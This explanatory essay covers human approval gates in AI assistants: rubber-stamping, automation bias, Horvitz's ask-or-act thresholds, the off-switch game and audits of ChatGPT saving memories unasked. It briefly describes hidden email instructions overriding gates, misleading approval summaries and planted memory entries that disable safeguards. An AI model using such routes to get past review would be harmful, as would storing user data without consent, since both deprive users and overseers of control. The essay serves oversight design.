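# Human confirmation in personal AI assistants: when approval is control and when it is a rubber stamp

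## What a confirmation gate is, and how to tell review from rubber-stamping

A personal AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks in its user's own accounts. It can read mail, spend money, delete files and keep notes about the user for later conversations. It can also misread a request or follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email. Many developers therefore add confirmation gates, which are points where the assistant cannot continue until a person approves a specific proposed step. Some gates come before actions in the world, such as payments. Others come before memory writes, which create, change or delete information that the assistant keeps for later. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 widely used AI agents (programs that act through software tools as well as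 answering questions) and found approval at the moment of action in 15.

A confirmation gate does not by itself ensure careful review. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor calls human oversight meaningful only where it improves the resulting decisions, and contrasts it with a procedural formality. At a confirmation gate, that formality is rubber-stamping, which means approving a request without the scrutiny that would lead the person to refuse a bad one. Careful review and rubber-stamping are hard for an observer to tell apart because both usually end in the same click.

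In an invented but ordinary case, a user types "tidy my inbox, get rid of the old newsletters". The assistant lists five years of mail, opens a few hundred messages and sorts them by sender, all without changing the mailbox. The next step would delete 1,340 messages from 62 senders. The software records this step as a pending action, which has no effect until somebody approves it. The user, who is in a supermarket queue, gets an approval prompt on their phone that reads "Delete 1,340 messages?", with the buttons "Allow" and "Deny". One of the 62 senders is an airline, and its messages include two tickets for next month as well as advertisements. Deleting the tickets would be overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for.

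### The four parts of a gate

Whether the tickets survive depends on what triggers the gate, what the person sees, which answers are possible and what enforces the answer.

In the inbox case, deletion is the trigger. Wang and colleagues found a wide range of other triggers in use. Some products ask before every action, and others only when a step would reach outside a sandbox, a closed-off area where software can do limited damage. Others ask when a command is on a list of dangerous ones, when the estimated risk is high, or when the model's own confidence is low. Many triggers amount to standing rules, which are decisions made in advance to allow, ask about or never permit a whole class of actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) puts such rules in a fixed order. The software first blocks whatever a "never" rule forbids, then lets through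 whatever an "allow" rule permits, and asks a person only about the rest. An inbox assistant that follows this order might be forbidden to empty the trash, free to archive, and required to ask before deleting.

The person in the example sees a number that is accurate but useless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary, a colored mark for how easily the user could undo the step, and a panel that opens to show the assistant's reasons. Actual prompts are often less helpful. Wang and colleagues observed that the most informative displays, such as a before-and-after view of a changed file, accompany the rarer kinds of approval, while the everyday prompt shows one line of raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but, if approved, authorizes whatever code the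 script contains. A prompt can also be deliberately misleading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks in which the reviewer sees a harmless-looking summary of a harmful step.

A confirmation prompt needs at least "Allow" and "Deny". According to Wang and colleagues, the most common set of answers in products adds an option to remember the answer, usually "always allow", and each click on it permanently widens what the assistant may do without asking. A "Modify" button would let the user strike the airline from the list and approve the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the assistant stay paused when nobody answers, and that the prompt make this clear.

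Users cannot see how a confirmation gate is enforced. A weak gate is just an instruction to the model, such as "ask before you delete", and it works only as long as the model complies. Wang and colleagues, writing about user-written policies, consider this no better than asking the agent to promise to behave, because hostile text that reaches the model can override the instruction. In a strong gate, a separate program intercepts the delete command and blocks it unless there is a matching approval, or the operating system itself withholds access. The Singapore Consensus sets a similar standard, calling for agents to resume "only on the basis of an explicit, recorded decision". The record should also name the exact messages, because otherwise an approval for 1,340 deletions could cover a list that has since grown.

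### Reading, writing and undoing

A gate on every step would make the assistant useless, so designers sort steps by the damage they could do. The simplest division is between reading and writing. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), for example, describes a platform where AI agents help scientists run computing jobs. The agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without approval. Writing anywhere else in the home directory always triggers a prompt, because an agent could otherwise change the file that sets its own permissions. Submitting a computing job also always requires confirmation, even for users who have turned off prompts for routine commands.

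Reading is safer than acting, but it carries some risk. An assistant may find instructions in a message and follow them, so a design that lets it read without approval depends on confirmation gates for later actions.

Among the writing steps, reversibility matters most. Archiving a newsletter is easy to undo, a deleted email can be restored for as long as the mail provider keeps the trash, and a sent email cannot be taken back. Huang and Zhou pair reversibility with impact, the damage if the step turns out to be wrong. The pairing is useful because reversibility alone doesn't determine how much harm a step can do. Permanently deleting one advertisement hardly deserves an interruption, but a reversible change to a mail-forwarding rule might leak a week of correspondence before anyone changes it back.

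When the person should review an action also depends on how easily it can be undone. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, since the operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. Review afterward works if the action is easy to undo and somebody actually looks. The inbox assistant could archive the 1,340 messages at once and show the list that evening, when the user has time for it, and the user could recover the airline tickets with one tap. If the assistant handled a payment or a sent message this way, the user could see what had gone wrong but not easily undo it.

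### Why people approve without looking

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. People who move in beside a railway line gradually stop noticing most of the trains, and users can similarly stop paying attention to approval prompts that have always been harmless. Approval fatigue is the related decline in scrutiny as prompts pile up. The Singapore Consensus notes that Perplexity and Anthropic both identify it as a core vulnerability of confirmation. Fatigue can also lead users to turn off the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that user review was a factor in 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, and some users had turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

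Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's proposal instead of checking for oneself, can affect even the first prompt of the day. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The AI product was fictitious, so the study measured deference to supposed machine advice. A user at a confirmation gate is in a similar position, because a program has already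 chosen the step they are asked to approve.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more of what you are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target and cut the share of displays that contained one from 50% to 1%. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Part of the usual explanation is that searchers give up sooner and demand more evidence before they say they have found the target. The effect also occurs in clinical practice. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones into the daily work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Expert readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers there than when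 they read the same cases in a session where half were positive.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) interrupted 60 people during a search task to ask whether they were thinking about it. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the tendency to miss rare targets. If that holds for approval prompts, urging users to be more suspicious will help less than asking them rarely and when they are paying attention.

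None of these studies used approval prompts, and finding a shape in a picture differs from judging whether a deletion is wise. The size of the effect also depends on feedback. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a larger shift toward answering "nothing there" when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Users of an assistant seldom find that out. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rare. The 30% miss rate therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate for inboxes, but it is a reason to test reviewers at realistic rates of bad requests, since a trial in which half the requests are bad may make them look more accurate than they are.

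### Why the approval rate proves nothing alone

Suppose a user receives 1,000 requests over a year, and 5 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 5 and approves the other 995, an approval rate of 99.5%. A second reviewer pays no attention, hits "Deny" by accident on 5 acceptable requests, and approves everything else, including all the bad ones. Their approval rate is also 99.5%. Most requests are fine in both cases, so a high approval rate alone can't distinguish perfect review from no review.

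Two other figures are more informative. The catch rate is the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses, and the needless refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses. They belong together, because a person who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100% and an assistant that does nothing. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach oversight through signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty. The theory combines the two rates into a sensitivity index:

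d' = z(catch rate) − z(needless refusal rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the reviewer refuses bad and acceptable requests equally often and so cannot tell them apart.

Take three invented reviewers who each see 50 bad requests and 1,000 acceptable ones.

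| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Acceptable requests refused | Catch rate | Needless refusal rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 40 | 100 | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| Lenient | 20 | 10 | 40% | 1% | 2.07 |
| Inattentive | 5 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 0 |

For the wary reviewer, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, and 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. For the lenient reviewer, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(1%) is −2.33, a difference of 2.07 when calculated before rounding. The two are almost equally good at telling requests apart, yet the wary reviewer lets 10 bad requests through and the lenient one 30. They differ in their criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before refusing. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity caused a large shift in the criterion but did not reliably change d'.

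Pressure can also change how readily a reviewer objects. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, with no significant change in d'. An alarming red banner on an approval prompt could likewise lead users to catch more bad requests only because they refuse more requests of every kind. That is sometimes worthwhile, but it wouldn't show that users understand the requests better.

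Ordinary usage logs rarely allow the calculation, because nobody has marked which requests were bad and there are too few bad ones. Rates of 0% and 100% are also a problem, because their z-values are infinite. A common remedy, which Caruso and colleagues also use, replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases behind the rate. If a user approves all 1,000 requests in the earlier example, this changes the catch rate from 0 to 10%, based on 5 bad requests, and the needless refusal rate from 0 to 0.05%, based on 995 acceptable ones. The resulting d' is about 2.0, nearly the wary reviewer's score, even though this user never refused anything. For a sound test, the tester needs to plant a good number of bad requests among enough acceptable ones that the bad ones stay rare, much as Evans and colleagues did with their mammograms.

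### What control requires beyond a click

A good test score shows that a person can tell good requests from bad, but control in daily use requires more. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The user in the supermarket queue has the power to stop the deletion but lacks the knowledge that would give them a reason to. Intentions are also a weak point, because people hand a chore to an assistant so they can stop thinking about it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers can encourage the right intentions by making oversight motivating and satisfying, which is hard to do in a pop-up about newsletters.

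People need time to understand what they are approving, and a prompt that interrupts another task gives them little. *Beyond Automation* warns that automation bias can reduce a clinician to a "procedural confirmer". It says people need knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to meaningfully challenge a machine's output.

The user must have a real option to refuse. The EDPS describes operators who have the formal power to override a system but don't use it, because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right, or feel unqualified to disagree with it. A private user has no superior to answer to, but refusing can still have drawbacks. If the only buttons are "Allow" and "Deny", and "Deny" cancels the whole tidying job, a user who refuses doesn't get the tidying done. A "Modify" button mostly solves this problem.

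The user's answer must also change what happens, which again depends on enforcement. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. A gate with no practical effect may therefore do more harm than the single bad step it lets through, if users conclude that the outcome was never theirs to decide and stop trying to understand what they approve.

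## When asking is worth it: the LookOut calendar assistant

Every approval prompt interrupts the user, so a designer has to decide when the answer is worth the interruption. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out an early rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test case was LookOut, a calendar assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut read it and estimated how likely the user was to want the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

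The estimate came from a text classifier. Horvitz trained the first version on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Few inboxes are half meeting requests, so without a correction, a classifier trained this way would tend to overestimate how often people want help. The program then kept learning from its user. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as a relevant example.

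Mistakes did little harm, because LookOut only prepared a draft appointment, which the user could edit, save or close. If it couldn't identify the day, it showed the most likely week. If it asked a question and got no answer, it withdrew the question after a while, waiting longer when the user seemed more likely to want help.

### Two thresholds

Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Then, for each option:

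expected utility = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

With invented values, the three options might compare as follows.

| Option | Value if wanted | Value if unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |

Asking is never the ideal outcome here, because a user who wants the appointment would rather find it ready and one who doesn't would rather be left alone. But asking is never a bad outcome either, so it is attractive when the software is unsure. LookOut would do nothing when p is below about 0.27, the point where doing nothing and asking are equally good (1 − p = 0.7 + 0.1p). It would act when p is above about 0.78, where asking and acting are equally good (0.7 + 0.1p = p), and ask when p is between the two. If it couldn't ask, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at 0.5.

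The thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window is worse for someone absorbed in another task, so the software should be surer before it opens one. Someone in a hurry loses more when help doesn't appear, which lowers the threshold for acting. LookOut had default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

Many of today's assistants can do more damage than opening an unwanted calendar window. Suppose the action is sending an email, and an unwanted email is worth −4 instead of 0. Acting is then worth p − 4(1 − p), and the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to about 0.96. The lower threshold stays at 0.27 because it depends only on the values of asking and doing nothing. At the new upper threshold, about four in every hundred emails sent without asking would be unwanted, even if the software's estimates were perfectly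 accurate.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller that keeps Horvitz's reasoning but learns its estimates from trial runs in which an agent tries different actions from the same point in a task. For each action, the controller predicts the chance of success, the burden of the interaction and the risk of a critical error, then picks the action with the highest combined score. Its options include gathering more evidence, which can spare the user a question whose answer is already in the inbox.

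Other researchers focus on what to ask. *Value of Information* (2026) weighs how much an answer should improve the final action against the burden of asking. The benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether agents find the few missing facts that would change a decision. A solver, a program that computes the best possible plan, calculates how much each fact matters, so nobody has to estimate whether a question was worthwhile.

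### When the user does not always look

The value of 0.7 for asking about an unwanted action assumes that the user notices the problem and refuses. People often approve without looking, so the assumption needs relaxing. The following extension is not in Horvitz's paper and serves only as an illustration, again with invented numbers. Let h be the user's catch rate for unwanted actions. With probability h the user refuses and the outcome is worth 0.7. Otherwise the action goes ahead and the outcome is worth −4. Asking about an unwanted action is then worth:

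0.7h − 4(1 − h)

At a catch rate of 50%, this comes to −1.65. The table shows the range in which asking remains the best option. The middle two rows use the catch rates of the wary and lenient reviewers from the earlier example.

| Catch rate (h) | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.27 and 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.61 and 0.95 |
| 40% | 0.80 and 0.90 |
| 21% or less | never |

As users become less attentive, the lower threshold moves much further than the upper one, so doing nothing becomes the best choice in most of the cases where asking used to be. For example, if p is 0.7 and the user catches 40% of unwanted actions, the assistant should do nothing. With these values, user inattention is mostly a reason for software to attempt less, though designers sometimes treat it as a reason to give software more freedom.

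Below a catch rate of about 21%, asking is never the best option, so the assistant should do nothing if p is under about 0.83 and act if p is higher. A user who approves everything has a catch rate of zero, so asking them only delays the action.

The 21% cutoff depends mainly on how much trouble a prompt causes when the user wants the action. In the example, asking reduces the value of a wanted action by 0.2, from 1 to 0.8. If a better-designed prompt reduced it by only 0.05, the cutoff would fall to about 5%. Making an unwanted action far more harmful, at −100 instead of −4, only lowers the cutoff to about 20%. Quick prompts can therefore be worthwhile even for fairly careless reviewers, as long as the speed doesn't make them more careless. The calculation also assumes that users never refuse an action they want. Needless refusals would make asking less valuable and raise the cutoff.

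*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is a published precedent. It models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to benefit the person but is unsure how much the person would value the action. If the person reliably allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot believes the action could be either good or bad. Waiting carries no penalty in this game, so even slight uncertainty is enough to justify it.

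Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then allow for human error. When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing an action rises as the action gets better, and E[π′] is its average. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting helps when the robot is uncertain and the person's answers depend on how good the action is. For someone who approves everything, π′ is zero, so the first term disappears. If the robot already expects the action to be good, such a person never overrules it and Δ is zero. Asking then gains nothing even if it doesn't burden the person, and any burden from the interruption makes it worse than not asking. The paper's example of a person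 whose answers carry little information is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch within reach.

The catch rate may depend on how often the software asks. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer checking 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests, after which reliability fell by two percentage points with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With that limit set at 25, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while the best policy sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

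That result follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, and other curves are plausible. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), simulated people improve as they warm up, then decline. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated advice instead of approval. Each piece of advice the user didn't need made the user less likely to follow the next one. Users made the correct decision 91% of the time when the software chose when to give advice, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. None of these three models was fitted to data from people using an assistant, so a designer can't use them to find the best frequency. Finding it requires measured catch rates, which researchers have begun to collect for coding agents and everyday assistants.

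### Wanting a say

Under Horvitz's rule, a question's value depends on the outcomes it leads to. Users may also care about who made the decision. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. In one task, the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. Students rated their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65 out of 5 on average, the highest of the five tasks, and their trust fell to 3.10. Checking the files for a graded assignment had higher stakes but didn't provoke the same reaction. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students reacted more strongly to the email because it was irreversible and someone else would see it.

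The researchers also found what they call delegation regret, dissatisfaction with an action the user would not have authorized, even when the result was good. The study was small, used mock documents and a test email account, and recorded what students said they wanted. It didn't test whether they would have read an approval prompt carefully.

Broader evidence also suggests that people value having the decision. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an economic experiment in which a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. Communication was one of the areas people were most willing to automate, which seems to conflict with the students' reaction to the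 email. But in their written answers, respondents often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say, so someone can be glad to have an AI write an email and still want to send it themselves.

The expected-utility rule can account for this preference through its values. Suppose a user who wants an action rates it at only 0.75 when the assistant takes it without asking. Asking is still worth 0.8, so it now beats acting at every value of p, and the upper threshold disappears. The assistant should never act without asking this user, however sure it is. But asking this often will produce many prompts, which may wear down the attention that makes the user's answers useful.

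Accountability is harder to quantify. If an assistant pays the wrong bill because it was 97% sure that the user wanted it paid, its calculation doesn't show that anyone agreed to the payment. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps permission out of the utility calculation and in a separate record, which only verified consent or withdrawal of consent can change. The software may not infer permission from the user's habits, and no expected benefit can make up for missing permission. It compares expected utilities only among permitted actions that stay within a limit on severe risk.

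This arrangement ensures that the user authorizes every action, but not that they understand it. Rubber-stamping may even leave the user worse off, because the record makes them appear responsible for a decision they never really considered.

### How often to check during a long task

LookOut made one decision per email. An agent that plans a trip or edits a set of images may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats deciding when to check such a task as a scheduling problem.

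The researchers began by watching eight people supervise existing agents, including Manus and ChatGPT Agent. Seven disliked seeing the work only when it was finished. The participants mostly followed the same routine. They checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there.

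Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a formula. Each step has some probability of success, and once a step goes wrong, all later steps count as wrong too. If the user has verified the work so far, the expected time with the next check at a given step is:

time to confirm
+ P(no error since the last check) × shortest expected time for the rest
+ the sum, over each step where the first error could be, of P(first error there) × (time to diagnose, correct and redo + shortest expected time from the last correct step)

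An algorithm works backward from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total. For a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, but only one check, at the end, when each succeeded 99% of the time. Checks should also be further apart when confirming takes longer or when redoing work is quick.

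The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact placement. Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules that placed checks at random, at many different frequencies. Schedules with very few checks led to a lot of repeated work, and in those with very many, the checks themselves took too much time. Their optimized schedule was only slightly faster than random placement at the best frequency. However, the simulated steps were all equally reliable, and careful placement should help more when errors cluster in a few difficult steps.

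Forty-eight participants tested the schedule by supervising a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut average completion time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference.

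The time saved depended on when the agent went wrong. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. They added 4.5% when it came late, since the earlier checks had found nothing. Each intermediate check was 38% shorter than a check at the end because there was less to look through.

Some participants wanted the frequency of checks to depend on how important a task felt. One thought that trip planning deserved frequent checks but that adding groceries to a cart needed only one at the end. The agent often failed at shopping, so a schedule based on error rates called for more checks than people expected for such a trivial job. Checking that often may annoy users, but following their expectations may leave mistakes undiscovered until the end.

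The model counts only time as a downside, so misplacing a grocery item and deleting a file are equally bad if they take equally long to fix. It can't represent an action that nobody can undo, because in the model the agent can always redo the work. Zhou and colleagues suggest future research on mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

The conditions also favored attentive users. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the time comparison used only trials with errors. At the success rates the researchers assumed, roughly a third of real runs would have no error, and a more reliable agent would make errors rarer. Checks would then save less time, and users would have less reason to look closely. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show how months of prompts affect attention. The study compared intermediate checks only with a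 check at the end, so it can't show whether people would prefer them to a check at every step or before each irreversible action.

Zhou and colleagues did not report a catch rate either. Their model treats everything the user has confirmed as correct, which assumes that h is 100%. But in their preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In the main study, 83% of participants agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors, but this figure reflects their impressions, not the number of errors they caught.

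## Memory writes: what ChatGPT stores and who approves it

LookOut asked about one appointment at a time, and the checks that Zhou and colleagues scheduled each covered one task. A memory write, by contrast, changes what the assistant assumes in future conversations, though it has no visible result when it happens.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software around it supplies the memory. The software extracts information from a conversation, usually by having a model write a short sentence about the user, and stores it as an entry. When the user later makes a request, the software retrieves the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model receives. The model then treats them as background facts, often with no indication of where they came from.

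Suppose a user asks for restaurants in Lisbon and mentions that the sister travelling with her is vegetarian. The assistant stores "User is vegetarian". This causes no trouble that day because the restaurants suit both sisters. Over the next few months, though, the assistant leaves meat out of recipes, a grocery order and a plan for a birthday dinner. To find the cause, the user would have to know that the entry exists and connect it with several unrelated answers. A deleted airline ticket is easier to trace because it is one loss with one cause, and the user discovers it at the airport at the latest.

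Some memory entries can also disable later safeguards. If an assistant stores "User doesn't want to be asked before deletions", that entry works like a standing rule, even if the user never set one. An attacker who plants a false entry can influence conversations long after the attack.

A correct entry can help, and a wrong one can do harm, each time the assistant uses it, but the approval prompt interrupts the user only once. In the earlier illustration, asking stopped being worthwhile below a catch rate of about 21%. With the same invented values, that cutoff falls to about 1% if the assistant uses the entry in 20 later conversations and its benefits and harms grow in proportion. This suggests that memory writes deserve an approval prompt more than most actions do, provided the prompts stay rare enough for people to read them.

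### What ChatGPT users can see and change

ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), saved memories arrived in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote them during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which composes memories from past chats, and in June 2026 it announced a stronger version. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, note that by September dreaming had replaced the list of saved memories as the default, although users could switch back.

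Users of the new system get a memory summary, a page that describes their work, hobbies, travel and so on. They can correct it, add to it, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, a separate feature called "memory sources" shows what information ChatGPT used to personalize an answer and lets the user edit or delete it.

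The summary may not include every memory, according to OpenAI's FAQ as cited in a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* OpenAI tells users who want to delete something to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to remove it from anywhere else it appears, such as the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

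These controls all work only after ChatGPT has stored something, and only if the user goes to look. None requires the user's approval beforehand. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a saved memory, but Zaman and Hoque found in their own trials that the notice did not always appear.

A practical reason for the change to automatic summaries is that saved memories went stale. ChatGPT might still recommend takeout in Singapore after the user had flown home. The new system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" by itself. Each such update is also a memory write, but few people would want to approve one just because a date had passed. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1% and factual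 recall from 67.9% to 82.8%.

Other users had come to depend on the fixed wording. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one person describes having used the old list as "a lightweight configuration layer". People who use memory this way lose control when the text is rewritten automatically, even if the result is more accurate on average.

Claude and Gemini appear to handle memory differently, though the available comparisons are limited. Zaman and Hoque describe Claude's memory as relying mainly on material that users manage themselves, such as project files and custom instructions. They see the greater risk with Gemini as information moving between Google's services, for example from a chat into a calendar. Glasp, which sells software for keeping one's own notes and so has an interest in the matter, wrote that in April 2026 Claude kept readable files that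 users could edit, while Gemini kept an automatic profile that users couldn't see. Zaman and Hoque found no memory records in either product's data exports, so they couldn't check how often the assistants save something without being asked.

### Two audits of saved memories

For ChatGPT, researchers could check whether users had asked for a memory to be saved, because its exports used to include a record of each one. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in all. For each memory, the researchers searched the user's message just before it for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", and found one in 84 cases, or 4%. By this test, ChatGPT saved the other 96% without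 being asked.

Zaman and Hoque repeated the exercise with histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated in February 2026. They examined 7,051 memory events from 766 users, looking for commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. To allow for typing errors, they accepted any phrase at least 80% similar to a known command. They found a command in 4.64% of the events.

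The two samples differ enough that the result is unlikely to reflect the habits of one group. Both audits rely on much the same test, however, and a keyword test can miss requests in several ways:

- The request may contain no trigger word. "From now on, use metric units" is a clear instruction about future conversations.
- It may be in another language. The trigger words that Dash and colleagues list are all English, but 48 of their 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.
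- It may come earlier in the conversation, since both audits looked only at the message just before the write.
- The user may have answered "yes" when ChatGPT offered to save something. The test would count that as ChatGPT's initiative, although the user had approved it.

The test can also misclassify an ordinary question as a request to save something. "Which store is open?" contains the trigger word "store" but doesn't ask for anything to be saved. Zaman and Hoque chose their similarity threshold partly because lower thresholds misclassified questions like "do you remember the news?" as commands.

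The main finding would hold even if the first audit had missed four out of every five requests, because the true number would then be 420, only about a fifth of all entries. The figures don't show whether users objected. OpenAI's documentation, which Dash and colleagues quote, says that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask", and some people leave memory on for that reason. Zaman and Hoque call the writes nonconsensual, but their test checks for commands rather than consent. Neither study asked participants whether they knew about their entries or wanted them.

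Judging by their contents, people might have refused a few of these entries. Dash and colleagues found that 28% of entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and that 35% of participants had health information in memory. OpenAI says ChatGPT is trained not to save sensitive information such as health details unless the user explicitly asks. The percentages are rough because a language model labeled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

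Zaman and Hoque, who also used a model, found health disclosures in 41% of memory records. This is less alarming than it sounds, because 62% of those disclosures were background details such as age or occupation, and the model rated 82% of all records as posing no privacy risk. Their more worrying finding is that an entry can describe a passing symptom, such as a cough, as a lasting trait, when the user who asked about it probably expected the matter to end with the conversation.

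Dash and colleagues judged 84% of entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said. A person asked to approve such entries would mostly see good ones, which makes a bad one easier to miss. Accuracy is also only part of the decision. Only the user can judge whether they want to see a correctly recorded diagnosis again while planning a holiday.

People might tolerate a prompt for each saved memory. The 65 participants in the first audit had about 32 entries each. In the second, the average was about 9, though the researchers grouped entries by conversation. Approving each entry would have interrupted people far less than the hundreds of prompts per session that led some users of AI agents to turn prompts off.

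Both audits describe the older saved memories. Repeating the audits on the current default system would be hard because, as far as Zaman and Hoque know, ChatGPT's export no longer contains memory entries. A background process that keeps revising a profile also has no obvious moment to ask the user for approval.

### A confirmed write, step by step

A memory write can pass through a confirmation gate like any other step. With the vegetarian sister, it might go as follows.

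1. The assistant proposes a candidate, which is the exact sentence it would store: "You are vegetarian". Each candidate contains one fact, so the user can refuse it without losing anything else.
2. The prompt shows the source next to the candidate, in this case the user's message about her sister. It also shows whether the user stated the fact or the assistant inferred it.
3. The candidate stays pending. The storage software keeps it out of retrieval, so it can't affect any answer (a later section deals with enforcing this kind of hold).
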